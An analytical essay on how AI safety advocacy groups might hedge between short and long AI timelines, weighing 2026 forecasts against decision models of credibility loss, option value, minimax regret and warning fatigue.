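# Hedging AI safety advocacy between short and long AI timelines

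## What AI safety advocates spend, and why the timing is uncertain

AI safety advocacy is the effort to persuade legislators, officials, companies and voters to act against the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. A small campaign group in Washington planning its work for 2027 could ask Congress for an emergency halt to the most advanced AI development. Or it could spend the year training staff, drafting legal text and winning allies in both parties, so that a strong law has support if the country needs one in 2035. The group has only a handful of staff and a short list of legislators who will take its calls, so the time and access it uses for one plan are mostly unavailable for the other.

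Advocates seeking emergency action already have a bill to support. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would stop companies from developing the most powerful AI until a federal agency has written safety rules for it. The bill would also outlaw AI that surpasses people's abilities or that people could not control. Food & Water Watch's *Congress*, a petition from an American environmental group, urges members to pass it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has also proposed a slowdown law, but safety experts replied in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) that it would still let dangerous work continue. A week earlier, in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026), one congresswoman asked how many more engineers had to issue warnings before the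 country regulated the industry. A group that wants to warn of an emergency in 2027 would find at least some legislators willing to listen.

A group that spends 2027 training staff will have missed the most important year if AI powerful enough to escape human control arrives in 2028. But if that AI arrives in 2035 or later, a group that spent 2027 demanding an emergency halt may have to ask the same offices for another hearing after eight uneventful years.

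### Credibility and political capital

Credibility is how much an audience will believe a speaker's next warning. Political capital is the goodwill, access, allies and attention that someone can use to get a policy adopted. People often have one without the other. A committee may believe a respected computer scientist who has no allies on it, while a well-connected lobbyist may quickly get a meeting with people who don't trust her forecasts.

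People talk of spending political capital and credibility like money, and the comparison partly works, since a senator who has just done a group one favour is less likely to do it a second. Unlike a bank balance, though, credibility can also shrink when its owner makes a bad prediction. An advocate who warns of a catastrophe by 2028 has raised a false alarm if 2029 arrives without one. A false alarm here means a warning of an event that does not happen in the period the audience understood it to cover, which may be much narrower than the period the advocate gave.

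Advocacy groups also share credibility with one another. In the March 2026 Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord points out that when people name a year and it passes without incident, the public may write off both them and "the wider community they are part of". The Washington group can therefore lose credibility through a stranger's careless interview, and its own mistakes can partly harm organisations that never agreed to them. Each group therefore has some reason to be louder than the movement as a whole would choose, because it gets most of the attention when it speaks but shares any loss of credibility with the others.

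Unlike money, some political capital also expires if nobody uses it. Resistbot's *No More Blank Checks for AI*, an open letter to Congress, asks members to cosponsor the superintelligence bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January. A bill that has not passed by then dies, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it and recruit cosponsors again from a membership that the November elections have changed.

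### How to read a timeline

The group is concerned with when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation. Ord's examples include systems that could take over from humanity if misaligned (pursuing aims other than those people meant to give them) and systems that double the global rate of technological progress. He picks this threshold because plans that would produce results after it are likely to be badly disrupted, so most plans need to produce results before it.

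A person's timelines are their probabilities for when this will happen. A short timeline means arrival within about three years and a long one means arrival in ten or more, though usage has changed. Ord cites the policy researcher Helen Toner, who observed that before ChatGPT a "short" timeline could mean 10 to 20 years, which is roughly what many defenders of long timelines now expect.

Nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive, so a careful forecaster spreads the probability over many years. Ord's main example is Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, who is one of the best-known people expecting AI soon. Kokotajlo forecast when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He thought 2028 was the most likely single year (the mode) and gave even odds of arrival by 2030 (the median). His 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point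 after 2050, leaving a 10% chance of arrival before that range and a 10% chance after it.

These figures differ because the curve is lopsided. AI cannot arrive in the past, so the curve is cut off on the early side but can extend for decades on the late side. Kokotajlo's tenth percentile was about three years before his median, and his ninetieth was more than twenty years after it. The probability spread across those later decades pulls the median past the peak. The likeliest single year can therefore be an unreliable forecast. Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by 2028.

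Ord also divided the same forecast by American presidential terms, which is useful for a group that lobbies Congress. The term ending in January 2029 got 28%, the next 35%, the one after that 13%, and all later terms together 24%. So a leading believer in short timelines put 37% on arrival after January 2033, which means the law for 2035 matters even on his forecast.

If the present term ends and no such AI exists, someone who held this forecast and had learned nothing else in the meantime would remove the 28% and divide each remaining share by 0.72. The next term would then hold about 49%, the following one 18%, and everything later 33%. This outcome would not refute the forecast, which gave it a 72% chance from the start. An advocate who had told a committee that such AI would arrive in 2028 would have a harder time explaining its absence.

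Ord's own distribution has a similar shape but is wider. His median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100. He thinks a policymaker who discussed either forecast with its author would conclude that the predicted AI could arrive next year or six presidential terms from now. If the same policymaker were told only Kokotajlo's median, "four years", they would probably take that to mean "between three and five".

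*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) told a detailed story of how superhuman AI might come about, and many readers took the title for a prediction. In November 2025 the team added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal (most likely) year and that their median estimates were somewhat later. The headlines continued, and in one the Daily Mirror promised to reveal "exactly how long is left". Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that it had been highly uncertain all along and could not confidently predict a specific year.

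### Forecasts as of December 2026

On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, the forecaster among them who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029.

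The largest cause was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues estimated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4%.

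They then projected forward in several ways. Extending the trend in AI's "research taste", its skill at judging which research is worth doing, in a straight line gave a date for the superhuman researcher of July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty about the inputs. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research and development it has automated pointed to late 2027, and workers' own reports of how much AI adds to their labour pointed to mid-2028. When the team kept only runs of their full model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median date was February 2027, and it moved later when they also required the runs to show a slower pace in May. These dates are close together, but several of the methods use the same METR estimate or data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent. The team published in a hurry,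 warned of possible modelling errors (which they thought very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions), and had not settled why their earlier model went wrong.

A larger and more varied group gave a much later date. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a poll, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026, of AI scientists, industry figures, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). The question concerned a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters'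 is 2047. Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, fell between the earlier and later forecasts, with a median of late 2030 for the first general AI system shortly before the November news.

| Forecast | Milestone | Median or headline figure | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo in Forethought, March 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 80% interval: 2027 to after 2050 |
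| Ord in Forethought, March 2026 | AI able to take over if misaligned, and doubling the pace of science and technology | 2038 | 80% interval: 3 to 100 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, April–May 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals, within a cost limit | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | Middle half: 2039 to 2065 |
| Metaculus users, between July and October 2026 | First general AI system | November 2030 | Middle half: March 2028 to October 2036 |
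| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Assumes no deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Range of estimates within the team |

The rows date different events, so the dates aren't directly comparable. An AI that can take over AI research, for example, may not be able to do a lawyer's or an architect's job. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, which surveys the November updates, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists other events that people try to date, including the "Point of No Return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. A group that wants a law passed has to succeed before that point, which could come before any visible takeover.

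But definitions explain only part of the gap; the forecasters also disagree about what will happen. An AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would also outperform a 90th-percentile professional at nearly everything the institute's panel had in mind. The cost limit, and the time a panel might need to agree, could add some years. Yet the median expert's answers imply only about a 20% chance by 2039 (a quarter of 80%, which is rough because medians of separate questions do not multiply exactly), while Lifland and colleagues put the chance at 35–65% before 2028.

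The November forecast rests on newer evidence. The institute's panel answered half a year before METR's report, and Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that nearly all forecasters over the previous 18 months had expected slower progress than occurred. Both facts are reasons to move towards the early end, but they are weak reasons to drop the late end, because the forecasts have been unstable. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charts the published medians of well-known forecasters since 2023. Most moved earlier up to 2025. During 2025 only Benjamin Todd moved earlier, while several others moved later. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding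 had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly changed, but by November they had changed a great deal. A campaign group that rebuilt its strategy around each new median would have reversed course twice in two years, which is less time than it takes to build a coalition in Congress.

Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under one half. He calls a plan bad if it assumes the crucial events will come after 2027, and equally bad if it assumes they will come in 2027 and has no fallback. He adds that a pause or slowdown would delay these events, so if advocates succeed in securing one, their warning could look mistaken.

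He asks for a hedge, which means choosing actions that give up some benefit in the most likely case to avoid being helpless in another. Ord, too, advises governments and civil society to hedge more against AI arriving early. But the Washington group has only one reputation and a short list of friendly offices, and it must decide what to ask of them in 2027 even though the decisive year could be 2027 or 2040.

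## A simple model of when to spend credibility

A small model helps show what the Washington group's decision depends on. All of its numbers are illustrative. Most existing measurements of credibility lost and regained come from disaster warnings.

Suppose AI arrives either by the end of 2029 (the short world) or around 2040 (the long world), and an advocacy group assigns probability p to the short world. In 2027 the group can raise an alarm, demanding emergency action because AI is about to arrive, or it can hold back and build support quietly. If it raises the alarm and AI comes early, it does an amount of good a. If it holds back and AI comes late, it still has its credibility in 2040 and does an amount of good b. Both a and b measure leverage, which is how much good a given effort does if a particular timeline turns out to be true.

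If the group raises the alarm and AI does not come, the group has only a share R of the credibility it would otherwise have had by 2040, so it achieves bR instead of b. In the simplest version of the model, if the group holds back and AI comes early, it achieves nothing.

### The break-even probability

Weighting each result by its probability gives the expected value of each action. The alarm is worth pa + (1 − p)bR, and holding back is worth (1 − p)b. The alarm is therefore better when the good it adds in the short world, pa, is larger than the good it destroys in the long world, (1 − p)b(1 − R). Dividing both sides by a(1 − p) gives the break-even condition:

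p/(1 − p) > (b/a)(1 − R)

The left side is the odds that AI comes soon. The right side is the ratio of the stakes in the two worlds, multiplied by the share of credibility still missing when the group next needs it. The initial loss matters only to the extent that it persists until then.

In one example, the stakes are equal (a = b = 1), and a false alarm that becomes obvious at the start of 2030 initially destroys 60% of the group's credibility. If the loss halves every five years, it falls to 30% in 2035 and 15% in 2040. The odds must then exceed 0.15, which means a probability above 0.15/1.15, or about 13%. If credibility never recovers, the odds must exceed 0.6, which means a probability above 37.5%.

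At p = 30%, the better choice depends on whether credibility recovers. Holding back is worth 0.70 either way. The alarm is worth 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.85, or about 0.90, if credibility recovers, and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 0.58, if it does not. Two advocates could therefore agree on every forecast and still disagree about what to do in 2027, because only one of them expects lost credibility with Congress to recover.

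### The value of waiting

So far, holding back has meant staying silent even while AI visibly arrives. A real group would watch for a warning sign, such as a serious accident or a sudden jump in measured capability, and raise the alarm then. The gain from keeping the choice open until more is known is called option value.

Suppose a clear sign comes in time with probability 0.5, and late action keeps 60% of the effect of early action. In the short world, waiting then achieves 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 of that early effect instead of nothing, so an immediate alarm adds only 0.7. The odds of the short world needed to justify the alarm rise from 0.15 to 0.15/0.7 if credibility recovers, and from 0.6 to 0.6/0.7 if it does not. As probabilities, the new thresholds are about 18% and 46%.

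| What happens to the lost credibility | Threshold if holding back achieves nothing in the short world | Threshold if the group can wait for a sign |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every five years, next needed in 2040 | 13% | 18% |
| Halves every five years, next needed in 2035 | 23% | 30% |
| Never recovers | 37.5% | 46% |

The 2026 forecasts fall on both sides of these thresholds, though they are for different milestones. Ord put about 10% on arrival within three years, which is too low to justify an alarm in any row. Kokotajlo's March forecast was 28% by January 2029, which is enough for an alarm if credibility recovers by 2040 but not if the loss is permanent. The November estimates ranged from 35% to 65% before 2028. The upper end exceeds every threshold, and the lower end exceeds all of them except where credibility never recovers. If the stakes are equal, how fast credibility recovers therefore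 changes the answer only for people whose p is between about 13% and 46%.

Waiting also depends on someone reading the sign correctly. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models an intelligence analyst who must alert a decision maker now or wait until the situation is clearer, and applies the model to Pearl Harbor. The Japanese fleet's radio silence was quite informative, but people misinterpreted it at the time. A false sign could also lead the waiting group to raise a false alarm. If that happened in one in five long worlds, waiting would protect less credibility, and the thresholds in the 2040 and no-recovery rows would fall to about 15% and 41%.

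Option value is a separate argument for preparing for short timelines first. Delaney points out in *What timelines to act on* that someone who wrongly prepares for early AI still has time to make a new plan, while someone who wrongly prepares for late AI may not. He makes an exception for work such as community building, which takes years and can't be rushed at the end. The argument holds for staff time and research, which people can redirect. It is weaker for a public alarm, because an advocacy group can't take it back when the forecast changes.

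### Regret when nobody trusts the probabilities

Forecasts have moved so far in a year that some people will not accept any value of p. They can instead use the minimax-regret rule, which needs no probabilities. An action's regret is the gap between what it achieves and what the best action would have achieved in the same world. The rule picks the action whose largest possible regret is smallest.

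With equal stakes, and without the option of waiting, the regrets are:

| Action | AI comes soon | AI comes late, credibility recovers by 2040 | AI comes late, no recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the alarm | 0 | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| Stay silent | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Silence has a worst-case regret of 1, and the alarm has a worst-case regret of 0.15 or 0.6, depending on whether credibility recovers. The alarm is therefore the minimax-regret choice in both cases, but at p = 30% with no recovery, silence has the higher expected value. The results differ because minimax regret gives no extra weight to the long world for being more likely.

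Minimax regret does not always favor sounding the alarm. Suppose b = 2, so that the group could do twice as much good in the long world, and credibility never recovers. A false alarm then causes a regret of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, compared with 1 for silence, so the rule recommends silence. In this two-by-two case, minimax regret always agrees with expected value at p = 50%, since both favor the alarm when a is larger than b(1 − R). An advocate who thinks a 50% chance of AI by 2030 is absurd should therefore be wary of the rule, even though it doesn't require naming a probability. The answer still depends on the stakes, which are as disputed as the dates.

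A group that can raise a partial alarm has a better choice than either extreme. In *Adaptive partial policy innovation* (2008), the economist Charles Manski studied how to divide people between an existing policy and a new one when nobody knows which is better. He found that the minimax-regret choice in such cases is always a mixture, unless there are large fixed costs or moral objections to treating people differently. He extended the result to a larger class of problems in *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity* (2009).

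The same reasoning applies here if both the benefit and the lost credibility grow in proportion to the size of the alarm. With equal stakes and no recovery, an alarm at 62.5% of full strength gives a regret of 0.375 in either world, compared with a worst-case regret of 0.6 for a full alarm. With b = 2, the best strength is about 45%, so the sudden switch from alarm to silence becomes a gradual reduction. But a partial alarm may be hard to produce. If a committee remembers one alarming press release as vividly as a whole campaign, the first statement does most of the damage, and Manski's result excludes large fixed losses like this.

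### Dividing time and money between the two worlds

Credibility is hard to divide, but a group can easily split its staff time between preparing for short timelines and preparing for long ones. The best split depends on whether the tenth hour of work achieves as much as the first.

If returns are constant and the stakes are equal, the group should put all its time into the more likely world. When the probability of short timelines, p, is 30%, each hour spent on the long world is worth 0.7 and each hour spent on the short world is worth 0.3, however many hours the group has already spent. At p = 51%, the group should move all its time to the short world. That would be an odd policy for an organisation whose forecasts change every few months, because a small change in p could reverse the whole allocation.

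Diminishing returns are commonly modeled as logarithmic, which means each doubling of effort adds the same amount of good and the value of an extra hour is inversely proportional to the hours already spent. Let p be the probability of the short world and x the share of its time the group gives to that world. The expected value of an extra hour is then proportional to p/x for the short world and (1 − p)/(1 − x) for the long world. The best division makes these equal, which happens when x = p. If the group's forecast rises from 30% to 51%, it should therefore raise the short world's share of staff time from 30% to 51%, a shift of about a fifth of the total.

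In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) used logarithmic returns to compare safety work aimed at early AI, arriving within two decades, with work aimed at late AI, arriving in the five decades after that. He argued that when a problem's difficulty is uncertain across several orders of magnitude, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the effort. In *Areas of endeavour*, he extended this reasoning to whole areas of work, such as lobbying for a range of related policy changes.

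His comparison multiplies three ratios: how likely early AI is relative to late AI, how well people today can aim their work at each, and how much work each problem will eventually receive. Colleagues at the institute estimated these ratios, with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. They thought early AI was much less likely, but expected the late problem to receive ten times as much work from other people. The product of the medians is 3.3, so an extra unit of work on early AI was worth about three times as much as one on late AI.

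Cotton-Barratt then tried the opposite assumption, that work done today attracts more work later and that this growth continues until AI arrives. The result then depends on the amount of past work on each problem instead of the future total. The median estimate of the ratio of past work was 3, which gives 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, and makes late work about 1.5 times as valuable as early work. He expected the truth to lie between the two versions. Individual estimates varied enough to reverse the answer, and he warned that the result depended heavily on the logarithmic assumption. If the ratio of 3 still held today, the growth version would favour early AI once its probability passed 25%. It may not hold, because his early period lasted twenty years and the short world here lasts three.

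These equations contain no term for lost credibility, but Cotton-Barratt saw the problem. If work on early AI grew too large and conveyed too much confidence, it might "look silly" when the threat didn't arrive on schedule, which would make it harder to get attention for the more likely late scenario. He thought people could guard against this, which amounts to assuming that R in the break-even formula can be kept close to 1.

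A year earlier, Ord (2014) had reached a more patient conclusion in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. Ord argued that people can't see decades ahead which risk, or which part of it, will matter most, so specific work done that early could be worth less than a tenth of the same work done later. But work that changes a movement's direction, improves its abilities or recruits more people is worth more when done early. Ord counted political influence among the general-purpose resources worth building first, because people can apply it to whatever the last steps turn out to be.

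In the model, Ord's argument raises b. A group that holds back spends the time recruiting and training, so it is stronger in 2040 than in 2027. If that doubles what it can achieve in the long world, and holding back still achieves nothing in the short one, the thresholds rise from 13% to 23% with recovery and from 37.5% to about 55% without it. But Ord was writing when expert surveys put human-level AI about 25 to 35 years away. A movement that grows 10% a year is about ten times larger after 25 years but only a third larger after three.

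### Saving influence for later

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a much more detailed model, with about forty adjustable inputs. A single funder spends some of its money each year on research and on influence over AI development, and saves the rest. The chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) goes well rises with the world's preparation along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. A computer searches for the spending schedule that gives the best overall chance across all the dates on which AGI might arrive.

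Under the best schedules, annual spending was mostly between 5% and 35% of the money, compared with actual spending of at most about 3%. The highest rate came from assuming a median arrival date of 2030 and a hard safety problem. Assuming the same problem with a median of 2050, the best rate was about 5 or 6%.

Cook assumed that influence loses half its value every 2.8 years if nobody renews it, because the AI companies that people have influence over may lose ground to others. He says he spent at least five minutes on each estimate, and sometimes no more. His plausible range for this half-life is about three months to almost five years. At 2.8 years, only about 8% of today's influence would be left after a decade. Putting b = 0.08 into the break-even formula lowers the threshold to about 5%, even if credibility never recovers, because the group would be protecting influence that was disappearing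 anyway. This overstates the case against patience, since a group that holds back can keep renewing its contacts. Still, the advice to hold back depends heavily on setting b = 1, which assumes that influence doesn't fade at all.

Cook and Corlouer also tested what they call a fire alarm, a period just before AI arrives in which the funder knows it is coming. Being able to spend 10% of the money during a six-month fire alarm raised their measure of success by 36%, and being able to spend 20% during a year-long one raised it by 56%. These gains are another example of option value. Yet in their model, the prospect of a fire alarm also increased the best rate of spending beforehand.

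Their alternative model, in an appendix, is closer to the Washington group's position. The funder has a stock of skills, people and trust that grows when left alone, and can draw on it for immediate results, for instance by asking policymakers for favours. The best policy in this model was to spend more slowly. With a median arrival date of 2040 or 2050, the funder should use up to about 3% of the stock a year, and with a median of 2030, between 5% and 10%. Cook and Corlouer caution that the curve they fitted to the forecasts gives AI very little chance of arriving within the first few years, and that a larger chance would justify spending more at the start. The November 2026 forecasts do give a larger chance of arrival in those years.

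Both of these models let a funder save first and spend heavily later, but this may not be the best approach to reputation. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Arcaklioglu and Eksin, 2026) models an online seller whose public score falls when buyers catch a false claim and recovers when the seller is honest. When the score adjusts slowly, building it up and then exploiting it earns no more than holding it at one well-chosen level. The paper's simulations show exceptions when switching between honesty and exploitation is costly, and when demand is seasonal. A lying seller is a poor model for an advocate who is sincerely mistaken, but the exception for seasonal demand may apply to advocacy because Congress is much more willing to listen in some years than in others.

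### Audiences that stop responding

Meteorologists face a similar decision when they issue weather warnings. Their usual rule compares the cost of protective action with the loss it would prevent. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies this rule to Aesop's shepherd boy. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, answering a call costs $60, while a wolf that takes three sheep worth $200 each destroys $600. The boy should therefore call for help whenever he thinks a wolf is at least 10% likely. Under this rule, as many as nine calls in ten could be false alarms, but the villagers in the fable stopped coming after two or three.

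In Roulston and Smith's model, a smaller share of people respond to warnings as false alarms become more common. In their simplest case, forecast probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, protection costs almost nothing, and the share who respond equals the warning threshold t, so a forecaster who warns only at 80% or above gets an 80% response. The loss that warnings prevent is then proportional to t(1 − t²)/2. With a higher threshold, more people respond to each warning, but more storms arrive without one. The best threshold is 1/√3, about 58%, whereas under the usual rule the forecaster would warn at almost any risk. Britain's Met Office was using 60% for its early warnings of severe weather.

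The gain from warning less often depends on the audience. For users mildly intolerant of false alarms, and a cost of protection equal to 1% of the possible loss, raising the warning threshold from 1% to about 30% cut expected costs by more than half. For very intolerant users and rare events, the saving was below 5%, because these users respond only to near-certain forecasts, which are rare. If Congress is such an audience, the Washington group gains little by waiting until it is sure, since AI may arrive before anyone is sure. Forecasters can also regain trust through practice because storms return every winter, while AI advocates may get only one or two chances. Roulston and Smith recommend publishing the probability and letting each user decide whether to act.

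Other models differ on what a warner should do once its credibility is low. *Optimal Credible Warnings* (Akakpo, Boucher and Boucher, 2018), a study of flood warnings, found that officials with low credibility warn at lower probabilities, and that forecasts containing unrealistic extreme scenarios can trap them in a cycle of false alerts and poor credibility. *Warning Against Recurring Risks* models an agency such as the World Health Organization. The agency downplays threats when its reputation is low, sometimes exaggerates them when its reputation is high, and reports everything it knows only when its reputation is in between. The Washington group therefore cannot tell from theory alone whether to be louder or quieter after a miss.

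### Shared reputations, opponents and warnings that work

The break-even formula doesn't account for the credibility that groups share. Suppose credibility never recovers, and a group counts all of the alarm's benefit but only a fifth of the damage, because the rest falls on other organisations. The group will use 0.12 in the formula instead of the movement's 0.6, and its threshold will be about 11% instead of 37.5%.

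Fear of personal blame has the opposite effect. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) found across ten studies with 5,342 participants that people were reluctant to warn about unlikely but large-scale risks, because they expected others to see them as alarmist and blame them for wasted resources if nothing happened. An individual scientist may therefore stay silent when a warning would help the movement, while a campaign group that depends on attention speaks too soon.

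Opponents can also change R. *Crying about a strategic wolf* (Kolb and Conitzer, 2020) models security warnings when an adversary can delay an attack so that the expert who predicted it loses credibility. The delays also make the expert more careful about exaggerating, and in some cases both the expert and the decision maker are better off. A company fighting regulation is unlikely to delay a profitable AI system to embarrass its critics, but it can remind every committee of the dates those critics got wrong. A credibility loss that would have halved in five years may then last much longer.

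The model also omits Mowshowitz's point that a successful alarm can delay AI and so look mistaken, and this omission is the hardest to repair. Counterterrorism officials face the same problem. According to *Public Warnings in Counterterrorism Operations* (Bakshi and Pinker, 2018), a warning may cause terrorists to postpone an attack, and the public may then conclude that it was a false alarm. In the model, an alarm that won a pause would achieve *a* but could still reduce the group's credibility in 2040. Cook and Corlouer left this effect out on the grounds that nobody could do much to delay an early arrival. Including it would also make *p* harder to state honestly. *Forecasting with Feedback* (Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, 2023) showed that when a forecast leads to action that changes the outcome, and the forecaster is unsure how policymakers will react, even a forecaster who wants only to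 be accurate may do best to publish a biased number.

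## The case for acting early

Many people who want the Washington group to raise the alarm in 2027 argue that their effort would do far more good if AI arrived by 2029, though not all of them think it probably will. In the break-even formula, this means a is much larger than b, so even a modest probability of early arrival could justify an alarm. Cotton-Barratt put rough numbers on the argument in 2015. In *What considerations influence whether I have more influence* (kokotajlod, 2020), Daniel Kokotajlo said his timelines were shortening and asked whether he should lean towards short-timeline plans, since AI safety might be more neglected if AI came early.

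### Why effort could count for more if AI comes soon

In reply to Ord's essay *Broad Timelines*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed that forecasts should cover a wide range of dates, but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. He gave about a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development within two and a half years, and 50% within five. Since that leaves a 50% chance of it taking longer, his advice also depends on his view that short timelines are more neglected, more dangerous and easier to plan for, and that work aimed at them stays useful if automation comes later.

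Preparation for early AI is neglected partly because there is less time to do it. If the Washington group spends 2027 through 2029 preparing only for early AI, and AI does not arrive until 2040, it still has ten years to prepare for late AI. If it instead splits its time evenly until 2030, preparation for early AI gets a year and a half of work and preparation for late AI gets eleven and a half. Other people's work widens the gap, because governments and donors have more time to join in if AI is late. Five researchers gave Cotton-Barratt estimates of the total work that would go into preparing for late AI, ranging from 1.4 to 30 times the amount for early AI. Delaney adds that the world does not yet take a near-term intelligence explosion (a rapid acceleration once AI does the work of improving AI) very seriously, which gives unusual influence to the people who do.

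Greenblatt also expects early AI to be riskier, and thinks most work achieves more in risky worlds, though he says this depends on his views about the risk. Delaney similarly argues that when people think a catastrophe is unlikely overall, most of the danger they see probably comes from AI arriving unusually early. Suppose AI has a 30% chance of arriving early, and that the chance of catastrophe is 30% if it does and 5% if it arrives late. The total risk is 9% plus 3.5%, or 12.5%, and early arrivals account for almost three-quarters of it. A group trying to prevent a catastrophe should then worry mainly about early AI, even though AI would probably arrive late.

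A pessimist may reach the opposite answer. If early AI would be catastrophic 95% of the time and late AI 70% of the time, more than nine-tenths of the good outcomes come from late AI. Delaney notes that a pessimist might therefore do better to focus on the scenario where success is more likely. But deep pessimism can also support raising the alarm early, because a pessimist can try to turn a short timeline into a long one by campaigning for a halt, and that campaign has to happen before AI arrives.

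Planning is easier for short timelines. AI that arrives by 2029 will probably come from companies that already exist, using methods close to today's, and the group can find out who sits on the relevant committees. Delaney thinks it is less clear what anyone should do now if AI arrives much later, after a long lull and a change of methods. Greenblatt expects people to think better about events that feel close. Ord argued in 2014 for postponing specialised work because it is hard to see decades ahead. The same reasoning favours doing that work now for someone who thinks AI may be two years away.

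Greenblatt's claim about how well work transfers between timelines matters most for hedging. He expects work focused on short timelines to remain useful if AI arrives late, and generally to do little harm, but he expects work for long timelines to be less useful if AI arrives early. A draft law written for an emergency in 2028 could still be useful in 2035, whereas a programme for high-school students that starts in 2027 will produce few experts by 2028. This is his judgement from experience, and he gives no data for it. Like Delaney's argument from option value, it is more convincing for research and legal drafting than for a public alarm, which can make people trust the group less. Greenblatt says people should keep such downsides in mind but that they are usually small, which advocates who want to protect their credibility dispute.

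People may also do too little work to prepare for AI arriving early. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that if early arrival has a 1% chance, the work will look pointless in hindsight in most of the other 99% of cases, and few people want to spend twenty years on work like that. He thought this aversion was stronger than people's preference for close and concrete problems, which pulls the other way.

Delaney weighs these arguments against several reasons for patience and finds the case for short timelines a bit stronger. He suggests that people should perhaps focus on the 30th percentile of their timelines, the date by which they think there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. That date is early 2029 in Kokotajlo's March forecast. For Ord it is around 2033, if we interpolate between his 10% chance within three years and his median of 2038. For the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert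 it would be the mid-2040s. Under this rule, people would plan for an earlier date than their median, but only some of them would treat 2027 as an emergency.

Delaney calls the rule very simplistic, because in theory people should weigh their impact across all timelines. He also thinks people with the same forecasts should specialise according to their position. Staff at leading AI companies and in key government jobs should concentrate on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones. He says work on US government policy matters on nearly all timelines, so his advice gives the Washington group less guidance than it gives a company employee or a student. But one of his reasons for patience applies directly to the group. If the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to heed calls for AI safety regulation, lobbying may achieve more after January 2029.

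### Why soften the message?

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defends early and blunt warnings on different grounds. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argues that many people who fear human extinction talk to politicians about smaller dangers instead because they expect warnings of extinction to sound absurd. He considers this useless at best, because it draws attention away from the main problem, and harmful at worst, because listeners can tell that something is being left out. He adds that listeners are more likely to treat a belief as shameful if the speaker seems embarrassed by it.

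Soares describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest claim any of them made was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that AI could improve itself, become superintelligent and wipe people out, and that this could start in as little as three years. If that official is typical, the other guests were holding back out of an unfounded fear for their reputations.

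Soares's main political example is SB 1047, a California bill that, in his summary, would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. While friends of his were helping to draft it, he advised them to say explicitly that AI threatened human extinction and to include rules strong enough to prevent it. The legislature passed a weakened version, which the governor vetoed. One drafter concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a weaker one might have survived. Soares pointed instead to Senator Ted Cruz, who said regulation would set America behind China, and to J.D. Vance, who said it would entrench the existing technology companies. Neither man was talking about extinction, and Soares thinks they had no reason to, because people who believed that everyone might die would ask for more than an annual report.

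He concedes that the episode fits both explanations, so it can't show which is right. A harsher bill would also have given its opponents more to attack, and it is hard to see which of them it would have won over. But the two sides may have wanted different things from the bill. A drafter who wants to pass a modest law should worry about losing votes, while someone who wants legislators to understand the danger may gain from a blunt bill even if it fails.

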